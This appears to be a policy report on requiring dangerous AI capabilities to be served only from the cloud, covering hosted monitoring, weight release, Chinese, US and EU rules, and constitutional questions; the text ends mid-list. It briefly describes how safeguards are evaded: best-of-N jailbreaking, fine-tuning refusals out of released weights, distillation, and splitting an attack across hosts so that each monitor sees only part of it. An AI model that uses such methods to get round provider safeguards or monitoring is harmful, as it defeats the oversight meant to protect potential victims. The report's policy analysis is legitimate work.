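# Cloud-only requirements for dangerous AI capabilities: effects on misuse, competition, local use and research

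## What a cloud-only requirement would ask of developers

A cloud-only requirement lets a developer of artificial intelligence (AI) offer certain capabilities over the internet from controlled servers, but forbids it to release the model files that would let other people run those capabilities themselves. Supporters want it for capabilities that could do great harm if misused, such as breaking into computer systems or helping to make biological weapons. No general law of this kind appears to be in force anywhere. The closest measure is a draft Chinese export catalogue of October 2026, which restricts the transfer of the most advanced models but not online access to them.

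The files hold a model's weights, which *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on release policy, defines as the numerical parameters that determine how a model behaves. Training sets these numbers, and there are often many billions of them. Anyone with the files and a powerful enough computer can run the model, copy it, or change what it does by training it further (fine-tuning). A model is open-weight if anyone may download its weights. With hosted access, the weights stay on the provider's servers, and people reach the model through a website, an app or a programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. On-premise deployment means running a model on machines that the user's own organisation controls, usually with downloadable weights.

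*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) distinguishes between a model as a tool and a model as information that people can inspect and pass on. A hosted service lets people use the tool while the developer keeps the information. Shevlane calls this kind of arm's-length use structured access, and a cloud-only requirement would make it compulsory for some capabilities.

### One request by two routes

Suppose a security engineer has the source code of a network program and wants to know whether an attacker could break into it. She asks a model to look for a flaw and, if it finds one, to write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to crash the machine or take it over. Defenders want working exploits because they show which flaws are serious, but criminals want them too. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model found thousands of serious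 flaws and developed many exploits with no human steering. One of the flaws had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it.

If the model is hosted, the engineer's request leaves her computer with a credential that identifies her account. The provider can reject the request at this point, before the model processes it. Next, a classifier (a program that sorts text into harmful and harmless) can check the request. For example, Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers Claude Fable 5, which is Mythos 5 with extra safeguards, through Bedrock, its service for other companies' models. AWS told customers at the launch that harmful prompts go to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and that a block can also come in the middle of a conversation. The model may also refuse because its developer trained it to,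 and another filter can check the answer before the engineer receives it as text.

The provider can also keep a record of prompts and outputs. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company keeps this record for its Mythos-class models for 30 days by default, because some attacks show up only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for instance, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt, hoping one gets through. Anthropic's staff cannot read the record by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation in certain cases, such as when an automated system has flagged it, and a log records each access. Commercial pressure partly determines how much a provider sees, though. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported that the company dropped the requirement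 after business customers complained, and that OpenAI had announced a way to monitor for misuse without keeping prompts.

A hosted provider can tighten its filters overnight for every user. It can also withdraw the model. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company disputed the grounds for the order and announced that it was disabling both models for all customers. By the end of that evening, people had lost access to a model that the company described as deployed to hundreds of millions. Fable 5 came back on 1 July (Lutkus, *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This*, 2026).

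The engineer could instead send the same request to a model she has downloaded. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two open-weight models. The larger is a 60.8-gibibyte file that fits on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller, at 12.8 gibibytes, needs as little as 16 gigabytes of memory. Once she has downloaded either file, the model runs on her own processor, even without a network connection. OpenAI does not see her prompt and has no account to close. The only remaining refusals are those OpenAI trained into the weights, and anyone who holds the weights can try to train them out. OpenAI can publish a better version later, but the old copy will keep working. The model card acknowledges that once the weights are released, the company can neither add protections nor revoke access.

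Before publishing these weights, OpenAI fine-tuned the larger model to cause harm in biology, chemistry and hacking, to test how dangerous it could become. It concluded that even this version stayed below the company's threshold for "High" capability. So gpt-oss is less capable than the exploit writer in the example, but a model that did match it would be distributed the same way.

Many companies also host open-weight models. AWS serves gpt-oss on Bedrock alongside OpenAI's closed models. Under *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps suspicious traffic to the closed models for up to 30 days but exempts gpt-oss. A user whom AWS cut off from gpt-oss could download the weights instead. Hosting gives a company control only while no other copy is available. For this reason, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), which covers the full range from internal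 use to full open release, treats publishing the weights as the step that cannot be reversed.

### The choices that define a rule

A cloud-only requirement for dangerous capabilities would have to specify which models it covers, what the developer must withhold, who may host the models, who may use the service and when the restriction ends. Some of the legal vocabulary already exists. *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), a draft US statute about disclosure, defines a model's "distribution mode" as open-weights release, open-source release, hosted inference or on-device distribution. A cloud-only rule would allow only hosted inference for the models it covers, perhaps with an exception for sealed machines.

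The trigger decides which models fall under the rule. Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, is a practical choice because a developer knows it early and an auditor can check it. Training gpt-oss-120b, for example, took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. Model size is even easier to check. Both measures only approximate danger, and their accuracy depends on the task. OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss model has about a sixth of the parameters of gpt-oss-120b and needed almost ten times less training, yet it scored slightly higher on a competition mathematics test when both could use tools (98.7% against 97.9%). On difficult medical conversations, it scored 10.8% against the larger model's 30.0%. NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, part of a US telecommunications agency's review of open weights, describes a more serious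 failure of a size threshold. The models that people use to make sexual images of children are far smaller than the 10 billion parameters at which the US definition of a dual-use model began.

A trigger based on tested capability is closer to the rule's purpose. In the running example, examiners would give the model real, well-defended software and see whether it produced working exploits. Ball's draft counts assisting in a cyberattack on critical systems as a "dangerous capability", and Anthropic's *Covered Models* shows a company applying this kind of trigger to itself, with extra conditions for any model that is a substantial step up in risky abilities. Somebody has to run the tests, however, and if the weights will be released, the tests must cover what a hostile user could add by fine-tuning. Even a good test may not be enough to decide how a model should be treated. *Who Does Withholding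 Delay?* (2026) calls a capability threshold coherent but incomplete, since two equally capable models can deserve different treatment if, for example, attackers already have a substitute for one of them.

A legislator could also use a ranking and cover the ten strongest models, for example, or every model within some distance of the best. This trigger adjusts to progress automatically, but a model can drop out of the covered group when rivals overtake it, even though it writes exploits just as well as before.

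On a hosted service, restricting one capability is milder than restricting a whole model. Anthropic, for example, runs Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from the same underlying model and blocks more hacking and biology requests on Fable. This distinction tends to disappear when a developer releases the weights, because the file contains whatever the model has learned. Shevlane describes how Microsoft researchers, worried about offensive output from their chatbot DialoGPT, published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text, but users could find substitutes online. OpenAI at first published only smaller versions of its GPT-2 model, which held back too much because they were worse at everything. Unless a developer can remove exploit writing from a model and keep it out, a ban on releasing that capability would prevent the developer from releasing the model's weights at all.

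A cloud-only rule limits who may host a model, but it could leave the service open to anyone with an account or require users to be vetted. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to roughly 50 organisations. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more, each of which had to meet the company's requirements. In October the company opened a programme with three levels of access, for which qualifying security professionals can apply. A condition on users works only if the host can check it. Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) explains that the June order required a licence for any foreign person's access, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so everyone, including Americans, lost access to the models.

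A rule on weights could expire after a fixed period, like the three-year limit Ball's draft puts on its suspension of certain state laws. It could also end separately for each model, once tests find little added risk or similar weights are already public. NTIA describes a staged version in which access widens as the developer learns how people use the model. If the rule had no end date, weights from 2026 could still be off limits when far stronger models are freely available.

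### Why the choice of host matters most

The rule's trigger determines how many models it covers. For each covered model, the choice of host determines who sees the requests, who can refuse them, and whether some legitimate users can use the capability at all.

Under a developer-only rule, the company that made the exploit writer would have to serve it alone. That is stricter than anything Anthropic has done, since participants in Project Glasswing can reach Mythos Preview through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as Anthropic's own API. The rule would also be awkward to draft, because a developer can run its own service on rented machines. Anthropic does this with Claude Platform on AWS, where it handles the retained data itself. The rule would have to depend on who operates the service, not on who owns the machines. A small developer with a dangerous model but no means of serving it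 could not release it in any form. Shevlane saw this problem early and suggested a central hub that would host many developers' models.

A certified-host rule would let any approved cloud company serve the model, which would change who monitors its use. On Bedrock, AWS copies a developer's model into accounts that the developer cannot enter, so the developer sees neither the logs nor the customers' prompts. For Fable 5, AWS's *Data retention* says that AWS keeps the content for up to 30 days and may review it, that Anthropic does not receive it, and that a request fails if the customer has not agreed to this. At the launch in June, customers had to share their prompts with Anthropic, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). A rule that covered only hosting would allow either arrangement. But if somebody spread an attack over three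 clouds, each host would see only a third of the pattern, so a careful rule would also require hosts to share what they find.

The most permissive version would also accept sealed deployment, where the machine sits on the customer's site but its hardware prevents the customer from reading or copying the weights. Shevlane describes weights that work only with a secret key held in trusted hardware, and licences that expire, which would let a developer end access by declining to renew them. He also calls control over locally run models "an uphill struggle". The main drawback is that the developer can no longer watch how customers use the model. Hundreds of near-identical prompts that would alarm a hosted provider would go unnoticed unless the customer was monitoring use.

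The table sets out who could use the exploit-writing model. The last column assumes that certified clouds may serve it as well.

| Would-be user | Developer only | Any certified host | Sealed machines too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software company that already works in the cloud | Yes, if the developer accepts it | Yes, if the host accepts it | Yes |
| Bank that may share its code with its cloud company but not with an AI developer | No | Yes | Yes |
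| Power-grid operator whose network is air-gapped (no outside connection) | No | No | Yes, if a developer offers a sealed version |
| University group that wants to study or retrain the weights | Only as far as the developer allows it remotely | Only as far as developer and host allow it remotely | No further than with a certified host |
| Criminal gang | Only by fooling the account check and beating the safeguards | The same, with more hosts to try | The same, or by getting hold of a sealed machine |

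In principle, the choice of which hosts a cloud-only rule allows matters far more to a bank or a grid operator than to a criminal gang. Looser versions of the rule do carry a real risk, because each added host is another place from which someone might steal the model's weights. Still, two legislators who agree entirely about the danger of exploit-writing models could write rules that differ mainly in which honest customers they shut out.

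### Legal duty and company policy

Leading US developers already keep the weights of their best models private, though no law requires it. They have commercial reasons as well as safety reasons. OpenAI (2020) gave revenue to pay for its research as its first reason for offering GPT-3 through an API instead of publishing it. Developers that keep their own weights private may not want a law requiring it. In July 2026 Anthropic denied ever having advocated a ban on open-weight models, while repeating that released weights are hard to guard or monitor and impossible to withdraw. It asked for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

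A legal requirement would therefore change little for a model like Mythos, at least if it allowed certified hosts. It would bind the developers that do publish strong models, to the extent that the legislating country could reach them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) names the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba, as well as OpenAI, among these developers. The requirement would also take away a company's freedom to change its mind about publishing. OpenAI could decide to publish gpt-oss in 2025 based on its own tests, but under a cloud-only law, a regulator or a statutory threshold would determine whether a model like the exploit writer could ever be published.

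Developers have voluntarily kept some models cloud-only for about six years. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019 and published the full weights after seeing no significant misuse. In June 2020 it offered GPT-3 only through the cloud, where it approved customers, reviewed each application before launch, and could cut off abusers. OpenAI (2024) credited this approach with letting it and Microsoft shut out several state-linked hacking groups, which could otherwise have run the models on their own hardware. GPT-3 began as a private test that OpenAI meant to widen over time. But when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it offered the model only to selected organisations for defensive work and said it did not plan to make it generally available.

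## The nearest existing rules in China, the United States and Europe

China's draft export catalogue distinguishes model weights from online access more clearly than any other government measure, but it does little to stop Chinese companies from publishing their models. The United States has never restricted published weights. Bills now in Congress might do so, and such a law would probably face a constitutional challenge. The European Union's AI Act does not ban publishing weights, but it could make hosted release the only lawful option for the provider of a dangerous model.

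### China's draft export catalogue

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries issued Announcement No. 48, which proposes adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to a catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. The Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) took comments until 15 November and does not appear to have issued a final version by early December.

The limits for large models are in an annex. According to Rong (荣, 2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, a model falls into the restricted class, which needs a licence, if its training took at least 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), it has at least 2 trillion parameters, or its abilities rank among the world's top ten. *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, explains that the draft also restricts models of any size trained on "important"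 national data and prohibits the export of any model trained on "core" data.

TMTPost's *10万亿参数大模型，注定要被关进笼子里* puts Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, at 2.8 trillion parameters. That is 40% over the limit, so the size test alone would make it restricted. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion parameters, but Rong places it in the global top ten, which would also make it restricted. Neither model's published weights would need a licence, because the draft excludes technology already in the public domain through open release or academic papers. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 also has over 2 trillion parameters, but it is closed, so the exclusion would not apply. The three tests therefore have the most effect on models whose weights are not public.

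A spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce said that how the rules would treat each way of taking a restricted model abroad depends on whether restricted technology moves from China to another country (CCTV News, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问*, 2026).

| What a Chinese developer does with a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Serves it to foreigners through an API, website or app | No licence needed |
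| Puts a lightweight version on users' own devices | No licence needed |
| Runs it on its own cloud abroad | Licence, which can be automatic |
| Publishes the weights | Automatic licence |
| Installs it on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary licence |
| Sells the underlying technology to a foreign company | Ordinary licence |

Suppose Moonshot trains a successor to Kimi K3 and a foreign bank wants to run it in its own data centre. Under the Chinese draft, Moonshot would need an ordinary licence to install the model for the bank, but it would get a licence automatically if it posted the weights on a public website, where the bank could download them. A cloud-only requirement would treat the public release as more serious, because it gives the weights to people nobody has checked. The spokesperson said the automatic licence is meant to support open-source AI, and the ministry expects these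 exports to go ahead almost as soon as a company reports them.

The draft makes more sense as a way to keep control over who owns Chinese technology. Rong traces it partly to Manus, which developed an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks with little supervision) in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. Meta then agreed to buy the company for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese authorities opened an investigation within two weeks of the news and prohibited the purchase in April 2026. The purchase would have given Manus an American owner, whereas a company still owns its weights after publishing them.

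The draft addresses misuse in separate entries on hacking. It would prohibit the export of technology for using AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and restrict the export of technology for using AI to find software flaws. The spokesperson defended the prohibition by arguing that terrorists or criminals who obtained such tools could attack critical infrastructure. Supporters of a cloud-only rule make a similar argument. It is unclear whether the prohibition covers a general-purpose model that happens to write exploits well. If it does, publishing the model's weights would be illegal, because prohibited exports cannot receive even an automatic licence. Hosted access might be illegal too, because the exemption for APIs and apps, as the ministry worded it, covers restricted models and does not mention prohibited ones. If read this broadly, the prohibition could be stricter than a cloud-only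 rule, at least for foreign users.

GLM-5.3 shows why the scope of these entries matters. When the Chinese company Z.ai presented the model on 14 August 2026, it held back the weights to strengthen its safeguards, because the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned. Z.ai published the weights on 28 August (Cornelißen, *GLM-5.3*, 2026). On ExploitBench, a test of exploit writing, the model scored 54.4, against 24.4 for its predecessor. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) links the release to the new proposals, but the weights had been public for seven weeks when the ministries announced them. Z.ai chose the two-week delay itself. It had no duty to register the release, and the public-domain exclusion should also keep those weights outside the final catalogue.

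#### The registration duty

Under an interim rule in Announcement No. 48, which took effect immediately, companies must register with the Ministry of Commerce before exporting any listed technology. The rule applies until the final catalogue comes into force. It covers selling the technology abroad, licensing it for use abroad and transferring control of its owner to a foreign party, including exports that had started but not finished by 16 October. Companies decide for themselves whether a technology is listed and, if it is, provide details such as the recipient, destination country, intended use and expected price.

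The announcement sets out a registration step but no approval step. The process was quick in the first known cases. Yuyuan Tantian reported on 22 October, six days after the announcement, that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and had since completed an open release and overseas licensing. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out that foreigners could already use DeepSeek's models, so the registration concerned the transfer of technology and did not open a new market.

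The form is poorly suited to open releases because a company that publishes weights cannot know who will download them. It therefore cannot name the recipient and the country, as it could when licensing a model to one customer. For public releases, registration mainly gives the government advance notice. That notice could matter more later, because the ministry plans to adjust the catalogue as technology develops and could remove open release from the list of exports that get automatic licences.

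### From monitoring to proposed controls in the United States

The US government considered restricting published weights in 2024 and decided against it. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had asked NTIA, the telecommunications agency, to weigh their risks and benefits. In July 2024 the agency found too little evidence to justify restrictions on the weights then available. It advised the government to collect evidence, compare it against thresholds set in advance, and keep the ability to act if the risks grew. The agency focused on marginal risk, meaning the danger that published weights add beyond that of closed models, search engines and other existing tools.

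Six months later, in January 2025, the Commerce Department's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* placed export controls on the weights of some closed models. It covered advanced models trained with more than 10^26 operations, under a new export control classification number (ECCN), 4E091. A company would have needed a licence to send such weights to most countries, with exceptions for companies from close allies. The rule exempted published weights. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open-weight model, since requiring a licence would achieve little if a foreign buyer could download something better.

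An American developer could therefore have escaped the control by publishing its model, much as a Chinese developer now could under the draft catalogue. Both rules also use the same compute threshold. Chinese policymakers could read the American rule in CCID (赛迪智库)'s *人工智能扩散框架* (2025), a translation that the Chinese government think tank prepared for officials in May 2025, but this does not prove that they copied the number. The American rule never took full effect, because the Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding the framework, two days before companies would have had to comply with most of it. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the administration released in July 2025, encouraged developers to publish open-weight models.

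The export rule had covered model weights but not online use. The June 2026 order against Anthropic extended export controls to providing access as well as to the models themselves, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

No current federal law appears to bar American developers from publishing weights on the basis of a model's capabilities. The administration's 2026 review of frontier models is voluntary, so developers may publish without taking part. The main state law, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report on new frontier models and notify the state of serious incidents. It covers both open and closed models, and developers that meet these requirements may still release the weights.

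#### Three bills and the power to block a release

Congress is considering three major proposals, none of which is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the news outlet Transformer, describes how each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, organise evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. The proposals differ in how much a developer would have to do before a release.

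Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the clearest case, since it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Publishing weights is a form of release, so developers would need a licence to publish the weights of any model the bill covers. The bill is broader than a cloud-only rule because hosted models would also need approval. The regulator could make a particular model cloud-only by approving a hosted version and refusing to approve the release of its weights.

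Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act also includes a power to block publication, but it sets no binding federal safety standards. So a developer could not check its model against a federal standard in advance, and would learn whether it may publish only when the regulator acts or declines to act.

Commentators dispute whether the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, amounts to a licence to publish. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and allow the government to block a model they found dangerous. A licence requires a developer to wait for the government's approval, whereas a veto lets it go ahead unless the government objects. The difference is modest for a hosted model, because the government can still order the provider to switch it off after launch. With published weights, a veto is useful only before the release. A regulator that took the power seriously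 would want notice of every planned publication and time to test the model, and a developer would be unwise to publish during the tests. The veto would then work much like a licence. How much like one would depend on whether the developer had to give notice, how long the government could take, and what happened if it missed the deadline.

The SAFE AI Act draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. This liability would not ban publishing weights, but it could burden companies that publish them more than those that don't, because they cannot correct a harmful fault in other people's copies. How much it discouraged publication would depend on whether developers remained liable after someone else retrained their models.

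### Whether the First Amendment protects weights

The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from abridging freedom of speech. No court appears to have decided whether model weights count as speech. The nearest cases concern computer programs and support arguments on both sides.

In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. The US government classed strong encryption as a weapon and told him he needed an export licence. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states ruled for him. The judges reasoned that source code was expression because programmers read it to learn one another's ideas. The full court withdrew this opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, so the ruling is not a binding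 precedent. Another appeals court reached a similar conclusion about source code in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), and that ruling is a binding precedent.

Weights are a harder case than source code, because nobody can read billions of numbers and follow the author's reasoning as a programmer can with code. The *Bernstein* panel expressly left open whether its ruling would extend to object code, the form of a program that machines run and people rarely read. However, researchers exchange weights to communicate results, and they study the numbers to find out how a model works. A developer can also argue that its choices about what a model should say or refuse are editorial choices. But in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to hold, at an early stage, that a chatbot's output was speech.

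Even if weights are speech, the government may still be able to regulate what they do. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a magazine had posted a program for unlocking DVDs. The appeals court in New York accepted that code, including object code, was speech, but it upheld an order to take the program down because the law targeted the program's ability to unlock discs, not any idea it conveyed. The government must show that such a rule serves a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing expression and doesn't burden much more speech than necessary. This test is demanding, but governments often pass it. A rule that targets speech because of its content usually has to meet strict scrutiny, which few laws survive.

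The test that applies could depend on the capability. An exploit crashes a machine whether or not anybody understands it, so a rule on exploit-writing models looks like a rule about function. Instructions for growing a dangerous virus do harm because a person reads them and acts on them, so a rule that covered a model for giving such instructions would look more like a restriction on content. The government would then probably rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving terrorist groups training and expert advice, even in the form of speech. That decision concerned help that people gave to named groups under the groups' direction or in coordination with them. Publishing a file for everybody is different, and the Court said it was not deciding about independent speech.

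#### Prior restraint and licensing

A prior restraint is an order or licensing system that stops speech before it happens, rather than punishing it afterwards. American courts are especially hostile to prior restraints. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not overcome the heavy presumption against such orders. In *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), a judge did temporarily stop a magazine from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case six months later, after others had published similar information.

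A cloud-only rule would have to block publication of weights in advance, because restricting them afterwards achieves little. If a court regarded weights as protected speech, the government would have to defend the rule as a prior restraint or persuade the court that it regulated only what the weights do. The *Progressive* case suggests that the government's strongest argument would be evidence that the particular model poses a specific and severe danger, and that this argument could fail once somebody else publishes an equivalent model.

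The licensing procedure may matter as much as the danger. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that licensed films, the Supreme Court set conditions for systems that license speech by content. The official must decide within a short, fixed time, and a court must be able to rule promptly. To stop the speech, the official must go to court and prove the case. The Court requires less when a permit does not depend on content. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), which concerned permits for large gatherings in parks, the Court found it sufficient that officials had clear standards to follow and applicants could challenge a refusal in court.

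A licensing law for weights would therefore have its best chance in court if it covered only models that had shown a defined capability in tests, such as producing working exploits against well-defended software. It would give the regulator perhaps 60 days to decide, allow publication if the regulator missed the deadline, and send any refusal to a judge with the test results. A law that let an official refuse any "dangerous" model, with no deadline, would repeat the faults that the *Bernstein* panel found in the encryption rules. The government could add that the restriction is narrower than a complete ban, because people would still have hosted access to the model and could write about it. Researchers would reply that they need the weights themselves, for the same reason that Bernstein needed to publish his program and not only a description of it.

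The encryption dispute also produced a milder rule. From January 2000, the US government let people publish encryption source code on the internet without prior review if they told it where the code was. This resembles China's registration duty more than a licence. A duty to notify is much easier to defend in court, but it gives the government no power to keep a dangerous model in the cloud.

### How European law could leave only hosted release

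European law also protects freedom of expression, but it allows proportionate restrictions and has no presumption against prior restraint as strong as the American one. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, has applied to providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. It covers providers anywhere in the world that place a model on the EU market, including by offering its weights for download.

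The Act places lighter duties on most open-weight models. A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence, and publishes its weights and basic information about it, can skip much of the technical documentation that others must prepare. This exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, which roughly means models capable enough to cause serious harm across the Union. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Chinese figure. A provider can try to rebut this presumption, and the European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

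A provider of a model with systemic risk must test it, including with simulated attacks, and must assess and reduce the risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties are the same for open and closed models, but a closed provider has more ways to meet them. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary code that independent experts drafted for the Commission, describes how providers can meet these duties. Every signatory must examine a set of risks that includes cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It must decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable, and may release a model only if the risk stays within that level.

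Suppose the provider of the exploit-writing model from the earlier example finds in testing that, without safeguards, the model would give criminals an unacceptable amount of help. Filters, monitoring and account bans might reduce the risk on a hosted service, but publishing the weights would leave the provider with little beyond trained refusals. The code requires safeguards robust enough for the planned release method, and it says they must withstand attacks such as fine-tuning. If the provider cannot show that its refusals would survive, it cannot publish the weights and still follow the code. It can offer the hosted version, keep the model to itself, or train a less dangerous one. The code's examples of safeguards include keeping the weights off public download at first and limiting API access to vetted users.

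So in practice, hosting could be the only lawful way for a provider to offer a particular model in Europe. This would follow from the provider's own tests rather than a general rule about capabilities, and it could change if someone invented safeguards that fine-tuning cannot remove. The code is voluntary, and Meta, then a leading publisher of open weights, declined to sign it. A company that doesn't sign must still satisfy the Act by other means, but it has more room to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

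Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But neither the Act nor the code requires the Commission to approve a model before its release. A signatory has to give the Commission's AI Office a report on the model's risks by the time the model goes on the market, or in some cases slightly later. If the office disagrees with the report, it can demand changes to the service when the model is hosted, but once the weights are public it can do little more than fine the provider and have the official download removed.

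## The case for serving dangerous capabilities only from the cloud

The case for a cloud-only rule begins with a difference in what a developer can undo. A company that regrets hosting a model can switch it off, but a company that regrets publishing a model's weights cannot get them back. Supporters build on this difference with four premises:

1. Some AI capabilities could help a few people cause mass harm, for example by spreading an engineered virus or disabling a power grid.
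2. Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies or make their holders keep the safeguards.
3. A provider that hosts a model can still refuse requests, watch for misuse, correct faults and withdraw the service.
4. Most people with a legitimate use for the capability can do their work through hosted access.

They conclude that developers should offer such capabilities only through hosted access.

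In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Seger, Dreksler and colleagues made a similar argument about models they expected in the near future, but did not claim that any model of the time was too dangerous to publish. They also explained why openness, which has helped defenders of ordinary software, might favour attackers in AI. A flaw in a model takes time and money to study, often has no simple fix, and can persist in products that other companies have built on the model. An attacker with the weights can disable the safeguards and train the model for new tasks straight away.

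### Why nobody can take weights back

Suppose a developer publishes the exploit-writing model from the earlier example and learns a month later that it can break into the controllers of water-treatment plants. The developer can release a corrected version, but Seger and colleagues point out that malicious users have a reason to keep the old one. A licence offers little extra protection. Meta's licence for its open-weight models prohibited military use, but *Beyond the Binary* reports that people allegedly used the models for Chinese military purposes.

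Testing a model before release also protects people less than it seems to, because users alter what they download and nobody has to test the altered versions. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, describe how people fine-tune a published model, merge it with others, shrink it to run on less powerful machines or build it into an agent, and then upload the result for others to alter again.

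Opponents of restriction largely accept this premise. In an open letter defending open weights, Microsoft (2026) and other companies acknowledged that developers cannot control weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace. However, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes ways to identify a variant's base model and to watermark weights so that investigators can recognise modified copies. Websites that distribute models can also check who their customers are. But none of these measures stops a gang that already has the weights and runs them on its own machines.

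### Shevlane's two conditions

Shevlane gives the fullest account of what a provider gains by keeping the weights, an approach he calls structured access. He compares it to the way laboratories make DNA to order. Researchers can buy the sequences they need without owning a synthesis machine, and the laboratory can screen each order for danger.

To get similar control over an AI system, a developer must restrict how people use it and prevent them from escaping those restrictions by modifying the system, reverse-engineering it or building their own version.

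A developer can restrict how a model is used by changing the model itself or by controlling access to it. To keep people from using its model for medical diagnosis, it could remove medical text from the training data, but this would also make the model worse for medical researchers. It could instead ask customers what they want the model for and turn away those who plan to diagnose patients.

Neither kind of restriction would last without the second condition. A user with the weights could teach the model medicine again, and a user with the training code and data could repeat the training with medicine included. Even a user with none of these could collect many of the model's answers and train a new model on them (distillation). So the provider has to protect its servers from theft and may need to limit how many requests each customer can send.

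Shevlane concluded that a developer cannot instead publish just enough information for good uses, because anyone who knows enough to run a model for a good purpose can also run it for a bad one.

He did not rule out building restrictions into software that runs on users' own machines. One method adds extra weights that don't affect a model's performance unless somebody alters them, which changes it drastically. Self-driving cars may need such protections because they cannot rely on a constant internet connection. But a developer cannot see how people use local software, and it has to turn most of its rules into code before releasing the software.

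A provider that hosts a model can judge which uses to allow and revise those judgements later, but nobody does this for a model that users have downloaded. Under its early rules for GPT-3, for example, OpenAI generally allowed customers to extract keywords from a text, prohibited spam, and judged other uses, such as writing social media posts, case by case.

Shevlane also wanted hosted services to offer more than answers to prompts. A provider could let customers fine-tune a model remotely after vetting the changes, or run a researcher's analysis program on the weights and send back the results. Offering more of these services would let providers serve more legitimate users without handing over the weights.

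#### The objection about power

One objection to structured access is that it gives AI companies too much power. Shevlane replies that publishing a model gives each person the freedom to use it but no say over how others use it. Wider access also doesn't always help the weak. Handcuffs, for example, are widely available, but they mainly help the police, who have the authority to make arrests. He suggests that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access, so that companies would not decide alone.

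This is a good answer to the worry that companies will make the rules, but a less convincing one to the worry about dependence. Someone who holds the weights can keep using the model after the provider withdraws it. A government that sets the access rules can also cut people off, as happened when the June 2026 order led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5.

### Three tiers of access

Toh and Jain would withhold weights only for the most capable or consequential systems. They propose three tiers of access:

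| Tier | Purpose | Who gets access | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI for Learning | Education and training | Anyone, even anonymously | Open |
| 2. AI for Exploration | Research and development | Registered users, with stricter checks for more capable systems | Open or restricted, depending on capability |
| 3. Full-Scale Frontier AI | The most capable systems and the most consequential work | Vetted organisations, with records of use | Not publicly downloadable |

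An independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, would rate each system on four scales:

- **Capability.** Training compute gives a rough first estimate and benchmark scores a better one, but tests for dangerous capabilities should mostly decide between Tiers 2 and 3.
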